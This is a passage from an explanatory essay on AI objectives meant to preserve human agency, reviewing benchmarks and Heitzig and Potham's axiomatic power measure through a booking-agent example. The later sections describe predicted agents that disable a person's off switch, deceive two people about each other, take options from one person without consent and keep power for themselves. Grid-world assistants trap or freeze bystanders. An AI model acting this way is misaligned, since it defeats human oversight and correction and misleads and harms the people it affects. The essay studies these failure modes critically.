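They then ran a study in which 18 people each spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was an untrained model limited to suggestions of 20 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

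| | Empower | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

When asked which assistant they would enjoy using more, 78% of participants chose Empower. Only 61% found its suggestions more relevant, and the group was so small that this result could easily be due to chance.

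People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less, but the study is weaker evidence about empowerment. Ellis and colleagues estimate only an upper bound on empowerment, based on how unpredictable the programmer's next piece of text is. A programmer who had lost track of her own code would also be unpredictable. The human study also used a much looser threshold, η = 4, which accepts any stretch of text with a probability above about 6%. With that threshold, a booking agent that was 60% sure Ana would choose choir would sign her up. With the 80% threshold, it would leave the decision to her.

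### Testing whether assistants preserve their users' agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how existing assistants treat the people who use them. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through action, and it tests six behaviours that support agency, using 500 messages for each written by a language model. In one test, a user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to give up money for it. The assistant loses points if it steers her towards the money. Another language model graded the answers of 25 assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus.

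| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding manipulation of the user's values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries (declining roles such as a user's boyfriend or financial adviser), while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's Claude models supported agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values.

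The scores depend on debatable judgements about what supports agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, they often disagreed with one another, and the grading model agreed with their average more closely than individual raters did. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets. A user who has already thought through her request may want an immediate answer rather than a clarifying question.

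*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such problems arise in real use by using language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition concerns what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom, not the size of a person's option set, so a prisoner with few options can still be empowered.

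Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. That figure is probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

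Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A developer who trains an assistant on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. In some of these conversations, users had the assistant write complete romantic messages and sent them word for word, and a few later wrote that the messages hadn't really been theirs.

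*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes assessing agents that act for a user along several dimensions instead of with one score. An agent could complete its task and still fail if it hid an important trade-off or made a consequential decision hard to reverse. This would cover more of a booking agent's behavior than a test of single replies, but it would still assess only how the agent treats its client. An agent could do well by asking the client good questions and leaving every decision to her, even if it then cancelled Ana's swimming session.

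### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues studied people in Ana's position. In their simulations, an assistant helps a user while a *bystander*, whom nobody has asked it to help, pursues goals in the same space. They measure each person's effective empowerment three steps ahead and add it up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The harm to the bystander is

disempowerment = bystander's total with a reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant.

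The reference assistant acts at random. A positive result means that the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less influence than random behaviour would.

They also prove a condition that guarantees this. Suppose that, compared with the reference, the trained assistant makes ten extra moves that help the user, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each. If the bystander gains no more than 1.5 bits from everything else the assistant does, she loses at least 0.5 bits overall. This happens if the assistant chooses such moves often enough, even if it intends no harm.

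Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each set of abilities. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and pursue it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
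|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. When maximising empowerment, an assistant that could move any box got in the bystander's way less often, possibly because it had more ways to help the user. When the assistant could freeze people, its effect on the bystander depended on its objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed that she would move at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less to gain from freezing her.

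The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing her never helped the user. This second case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have let her out. An assistant that did nothing would also have left her trapped.

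These percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much, and they come from tiny grids whose simulated people never adapt to the assistant. But the mechanism doesn't depend on grids. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, much as the booking agent held all four evening slots for its client.

Yang and colleagues found that an assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 generated layouts. As a remedy, they tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, weighted equally. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward.

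Yang and colleagues chose equal weights for convenience, and they know of no correct answer about whom to favour. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take. A booking agent would have to know that Ben can only get to swimming and choir, and have the same information about every other resident whose activities it might cancel.

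## A measure of human power built from axioms

An agent that affects several people needs a rule for weighing one person's power against another's. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) use axioms to look for such a rule, as Pattanaik and Xu did for freedom. They build a single objective for an AI agent in stages, starting with a person's chance of attaining one goal, then her power over all the goals she might have, then the power of a whole population at one moment, and finally its power over time.

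The agent needs a list of goals that people might have and a model of how people would act if they had each one, but it never tries to learn anyone's actual goal.

### The chance of attaining a goal

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Ana is in the choir. Sen's work inspired the measure, but a *capability* in this paper is a number, C, for how well a person can attain one goal. Heitzig and Potham propose axioms for it, which in words are roughly:

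- C depends only on what is likely to happen if she pursues the goal and everyone else behaves as the model predicts.
- C is 1 if the goal already holds, 0 if she has no chance of attaining it, and in between otherwise.
- Until she attains the goal, C depends only on her prospects at the next step, and it rises when they improve.
- If two situations might lead to the same next state with the same probability, her prospects in that state don't affect which situation has the higher C.

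These axioms imply that C is an increasing function of the average of some other increasing function of C at the next step. They don't determine either function. Heitzig and Potham say that the extra axioms needed would be hard to defend or complicated to state, and that it is more honest to pick the simplest form:

C now = γ × the expected value of C at the next step,

where γ is a discount factor. C is then the probability of attaining the goal, with less credit for later success. If Ana wants to sing, has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong box and gets her place one step later, then with γ at 0.99 her C for choir is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.89.

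Like non-obstruction, C depends on what Ana would probably do, which may not be the best she could do.

### One person's power

The next step combines Ana's capabilities for all the goals on the list into her individual power, I. The axioms are:

- Only the sizes of the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Power rises continuously with each capability.
- If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it doesn't affect which of them gives more power.
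- Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations gives more power.
- If two situations are unconnected and each goal combines an aim in one with an aim in the other, the person's total power is the sum of her power in each.

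Together they force the formula

I = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all goals on the list, with ζ greater than 1.

The first four axioms give a sum with one term per goal. The preference for reliable goals makes each term grow faster than C, and the discounting axiom makes it a power of C. The last axiom produces the logarithm. For example, someone with three options on Tuesday and two unrelated ones on Friday has six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 2. The axioms do not determine the scale, and Heitzig and Potham choose bits.

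The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all. With ζ = 2, the first person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, and the second has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. With this value, a person who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits, and a person for whom chance alone picks among the k outcomes with equal probability has −log₂ k bits. So if the centre allocated its five activities by lot, Ana would have −2.32 bits, whereas her empowerment would be 0. This argument requires dropping another of the paper's conditions, that every state must satisfy at least one goal on the list, because under that condition individual power can't be negative.

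The rule that only the sizes of capabilities matter plays the same role as Pattanaik and Xu's no-choice axiom. If every goal is either certain or impossible, power follows the counting rule applied to goals, so two situations with the same number of attainable goals tie, and one more attainable goal always increases power. If each activity counts as one goal and delay is ignored, Ana's power equals her empowerment under every plan, so plan 1 comes last again.

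Basing power on goals still avoids a serious fault in empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two assistants over three steps. The first lets a person flip any of seven switches that affect nothing she could want, but blocks all four of her possible goals. The second lets her attain whichever of the four goals she has. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the first assistant and 3.7 with the second, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would give her the useless switches. Her individual power is 2 bits with the second assistant, while with the first she can't attain any of the four goals.

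### Power across a population

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham again require that the total depend only on the individual amounts, whoever has them, and that it rise with each. Anyone whose power is the same in two situations doesn't affect their order, and neither does discounting everyone's capabilities alike. Two further requirements are less usual. Adding a person of unlimited power changes nothing, so that the measure focuses on those who lack power. And moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, must increase the total. With an axiom that fixes the scale for a single person, these give

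P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people,

where ξ, which must be positive, sets the aversion to inequality. One can replace the axiom about transfers with another that says some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to an equally powerful person. The formula is the same.

In the simple case where every goal is either certain or impossible, a person who can attain k goals contributes 1/k^ξ to the sum, and a smaller sum means more aggregate power. With ξ at 1, losing two of five attainable goals raises Ana's contribution from 1/5 to 1/3, while losing one of two raises Ben's from 1/2 to 1.

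| | No booking | Plan 1 | Plan 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's power, in bits | 2.32 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Ben's power, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aggregate power with ξ = 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | −0.32 |

Plan 1 goes from last place to first once Ben is included, because it leaves him a choice. The quality of the activities doesn't affect the order, since the calculation doesn't use Ana's utilities.

### The last bit of choice

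Someone with two attainable goals has 1 bit of power, and losing one of them leaves her with none. Heitzig and Potham prove as a corollary that if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, raising k other people from 1 bit each cannot make up for this loss, however much they gain. This holds for one other person when ξ is 1, up to three when ξ is 2, and up to seven when ξ is 3.

With more people than that, the protection can fail. Suppose ξ is 1 and three people have two options each, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2, or 1.5. If one person loses an option and the other two go up to five each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5, or 1.4, which means aggregate power has increased.

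Ben's protection fails in the same way if enough residents are in Ana's position. With ξ at 1, plan 1 is better only if there are fewer than six of them, and the plans tie at six. With the 20 residents of the earlier example, the agent would take Ben's choice away so that each of the others could keep one more activity. With ξ at 3, plan 1 would still be better with 40. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it on the grounds that each individual has some minimal rights. But with ξ at 1 such a right is weak, because seven neighbours with a small interest each are enough to override it, and the axioms don't determine how large ξ should be.

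### Variety and value depend on the list of goals

Suppose someone adds three broader goals to the list: some language, some exercise and some music. Ana can now attain eight goals if the agent books nothing and six under any of the plans (either three activities and three kinds, or four activities and two kinds). Six goals give 2.58 bits, so the plans tie. The measure reflects variety only because someone added these broader goals. Counting goals this way is Nehring and Puppe's attribute measure with a weight of 1 for every attribute.

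With the longer list, the formula also gives Ben 1 bit when only swimming remains, even though he has no choice to make. This is because he can attain two goals, "swimming" and "some exercise", with the same action. Plan 1 still has the highest aggregate, at 1.26 bits against 0.58, but under the corollary, losing his second activity would no longer count as losing his last bit.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals can distort the measure, because some goals may come in many more variations than others or be much broader. As one alternative, they suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. That removes the need for a separate list, but the result depends on how finely the agent's model divides the world into states, as relative reachability does.

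Value can enter only in the same indirect way. A goal either holds or it doesn't, so an activity worth 9 to Ana can't count for slightly less than one worth 10. A designer could instead use three goals: an activity worth at least 9 to a language learner, one worth at least 9 to a swimmer, and one worth at least 9 to a singer. Plan 1 keeps all three attainable and the other plans keep two, which matches the result from effective freedom. If the threshold were 5, all three plans would keep all three goals attainable, because a swimmer values choir at 5 and a singer values swimming at 6.

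### Time, uncertainty and the agent's decision

Aggregate power changes from moment to moment. For combining moments, the axioms allow three forms: a plain discounted sum, a form that favours peaks, and one that favours steadiness. Heitzig and Potham choose the last because they want to discourage an agent from sacrificing people's power at one time for their power at another. One of their axioms, that adding a final moment of unlimited power for everyone changes nothing, seems to rule out the other two anyway. The choice across uncertain futures is similar, and they again pick the form that dislikes variation. The result is

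L = −log₂ of the expected value of (the discounted sum of 2^(−ηP) over time)^ρ.

η sets the aversion to ups and downs over time, and ρ the aversion to uncertainty. Suppose both are 1, and ignore discounting. Two successive terms with aggregate power of 2 bits each give an L of 1. A term with 1 bit followed by a term with 3 gives 0.68, although the average is the same. An even gamble between 1 and 3 bits in a single term is worth only 1.68 bits. Setting ρ to 1 also has the practical advantage that the agent can compute L step by step.

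The agent picks actions at random, with probability proportional to 2^(β × the L they lead to), so a higher β makes it favour actions with a high L more strongly. Heitzig and Potham want β to be finite because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and an agent that maximised the measure might damage those. If the booking agent were choosing among its three plans and only the present moment mattered, a β of 5 would make it pick plan 1 about 79% of the time and cancel swimming or choir the other 21%.

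The client's request affects L only through the client's own power. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an agent that also has a task could instead use the measure as a constraint. An action would be permissible only if it didn't lower aggregate power in the long run. Suppose the client can attain one goal without the room and two with it, and that the effects last. The sum for the client, Ana and Ben is then 1.7 with no booking, 1.33 under plan 1 and 1.75 under plan 2 or 3. Since a lower sum means more power, only plan 1 is permissible. But the comparison is with people's present power, so if the pool were about to close for repairs, the agent might have no permissible action.

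### The earlier version and its experiment

Heitzig and Potham (2025) had used almost the same formula for individual power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, but they justified more of it as design choices. For instance, they called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", whereas in the 2026 paper an axiom about unconnected situations requires it. They also fixed ξ at 1 to protect a person's last binary choice, and they took a plain average over uncertain futures.

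The 2025 version also assumes that people expect the worst of any action the agent hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the agent a reason to make promises, not because it is realistic. The 2026 version accepts any model of how people act given their goals.

Only the 2025 paper reports an experiment. In a small grid, a locked door separates a simulated human from the square she wants to reach. The agent doesn't know which square that is, and its list of her possible goals contains every open square. It learned by trial and error with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β rising to 5. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved aside to let her pass.

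Nobody had rewarded the agent for any of these steps, so the measure can produce useful help. But the experiment used one map and one person, and opening the door took nothing from anyone. It didn't test how the measure combines different people's power, which determines the choice between Ana and Ben. The 2026 paper relies on proofs and small worked examples, and leaves larger tests to a companion paper.

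### How such an agent would probably behave

The assumption that people make mistakes leads to several predictions, including that the agent would limit the length of menus. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person picks the option she wants with probability e^b/(e^b + k − 1), where k is the number of options and b measures how reliably she chooses. Longer menus offer more goals but make each harder to attain, and her power peaks at about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With b and ζ both at 2, the best menu has about six options. She would get what she wants from it 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits of power, compared with 24% and 0.50 bits for a menu of 24. The model guarantees that sufficiently long menus reduce her power, but experiments on choice overload have found almost no effect on average.

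The agent would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. If the agent obeys at once, her C for her goal is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, C rises to 0.96, because most mistakes send her back to the start instead of producing the wrong result. A second confirmation lowers C slightly, because the extra delay reduces it more than the further drop in errors raises it. The 2025 paper recommended two confirmations for the same error rate and discount, because its calculation left out the delay in the final, successful round.

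An agent that can bind itself would make commitments. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, the agent can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the agent commits to what each button does, a perfectly rational person can get either task and has 1 bit of power. If it just does one of the tasks, she has 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't tell her which button does what, she has to guess, and with ζ at 2 she has −1 bit. A booking agent might similarly announce that it will restore any cancelled session on request within a week, so that residents could plan around it.

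The most controversial prediction is that the agent will sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, a person has one button that pauses the agent until she restarts it and another that destroys it, and the agent controls whether each button works. A working button adds to the goals she can attain, but she loses the agent's help while it is off. She can attain about 100 goals with that help and 90 without it. The agent leaves the pause button working if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to use it, because destruction makes the loss permanent.

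This falls well short of the obedience in Carey and Everitt's theorem. The agent decides based on its own estimate of how useful it is, so an agent that overestimates its usefulness might disable both buttons. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the agent assume a small risk that it will break down or start to minimise human power. They propose this mainly to keep people from depending on the agent too much, and they don't work out how this assumption would change the result for the buttons.

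The agent might also withhold dangerous options. The 2025 paper considers a pill that would put a person with about 100 attainable goals into a permanent coma. An agent that cares about her power in the distant future would give her the pill only if the chance of her taking it at any step was below about one in a million. Many people would welcome that caution about a coma pill, but the same reasoning could apply to any option that carries a small risk of lasting loss, such as rock climbing.

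### When lying raises the measure

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their agent might manipulate what people believe about one another. The 2025 paper works through a case with two people, each of whom can give way or hold out. Their chances of attaining their goals are:

| | Chance for the first person | Chance for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first gives way | 1/3 | 1 |
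| Only the second gives way | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both hold out | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If the two people correctly predict each other's choices, one holds out and the other gives way. But if the agent convinces each that the other will hold out, both give way. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises aggregate power from −3.32 to −1.83 bits, so the agent has a reason to deceive them both.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they raise aggregate power. That answer considers only the opportunity aspect of freedom. Both people have a false picture of their situation, and one of them would have been certain to succeed without the lie. The measure does penalise lies that make goals harder to attain, such as telling Ana that the choir is full. To discourage other lies, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about each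 other and what the agent's model predicts they will do.

### When the model of people is wrong

Every figure in the measure depends on the model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model. If the model overestimates how well people plan, it hides real losses, as with non-obstruction.

Underestimating people can be just as harmful. Suppose the booking agent's model sets Ana's reliability b at 1, so that she would get the activity she wants only 40% of the time from a list of five. With ζ at 2, her power is −0.29 bits with no booking, −0.15 under plan 2 or 3 and −0.01 under plan 1. The measure therefore counts every cancellation as a benefit to her, and rates plan 1 highest even though it removes two activities. If Ana in fact chooses perfectly well, the agent would be recording a benefit for taking options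 away from her.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that guarantees based on individual power apply to a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate. An agent maximising individual power can also exploit the choice of goals on the list, and they don't claim that it is a safe objective on its own. As a check on deployed systems, they propose comparing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain it by chance. A developer could estimate both from records of use, if they showed what people were trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the result as a reward, since that would corrupt it. The check could miss a cancelled option. Once residents know that there is no choir, nobody tries to join, and everyone in the records may still appear to get what they ask for.

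### When the agent redistributes power

An agent that maximises aggregate power may take options from one person to give another more. Suppose the booking agent has no client and could cancel Italian and Portuguese to make room for one new activity that only Ben can reach. Ana would go from five options to three and Ben from two to three. With ξ at 1, aggregate power would rise from 0.51 to 0.58 bits, so the agent would favour the change, even though Ana never agreed to it and the two of them would have fewer options in total. Some people would call this fair, and others would say a booking agent shouldn't decide it. Heitzig and Potham compare it to the redistribution that follows from maximising welfare, and again leave open whether it is undesirable.

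The aggregate excludes the agent's own power. In another example from the 2025 paper, an agent opens boxes of switches, and only the agent can read the labels on most of the switches. It gives people the switches they can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would delay opening the next box. People gain power at every step, but the agent gains more.

The total also depends on who is counted in the population. Each person adds a positive amount to the sum inside the formula, so including anyone with limited power lowers the total. With no booking, the aggregate is 0.51 bits for Ana and Ben together and 2.32 bits for Ana alone. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about population ethics and about who counts as human when the measure covers very large groups. Even in a community centre, a developer could improve an agent's score by leaving Ben out of its model.
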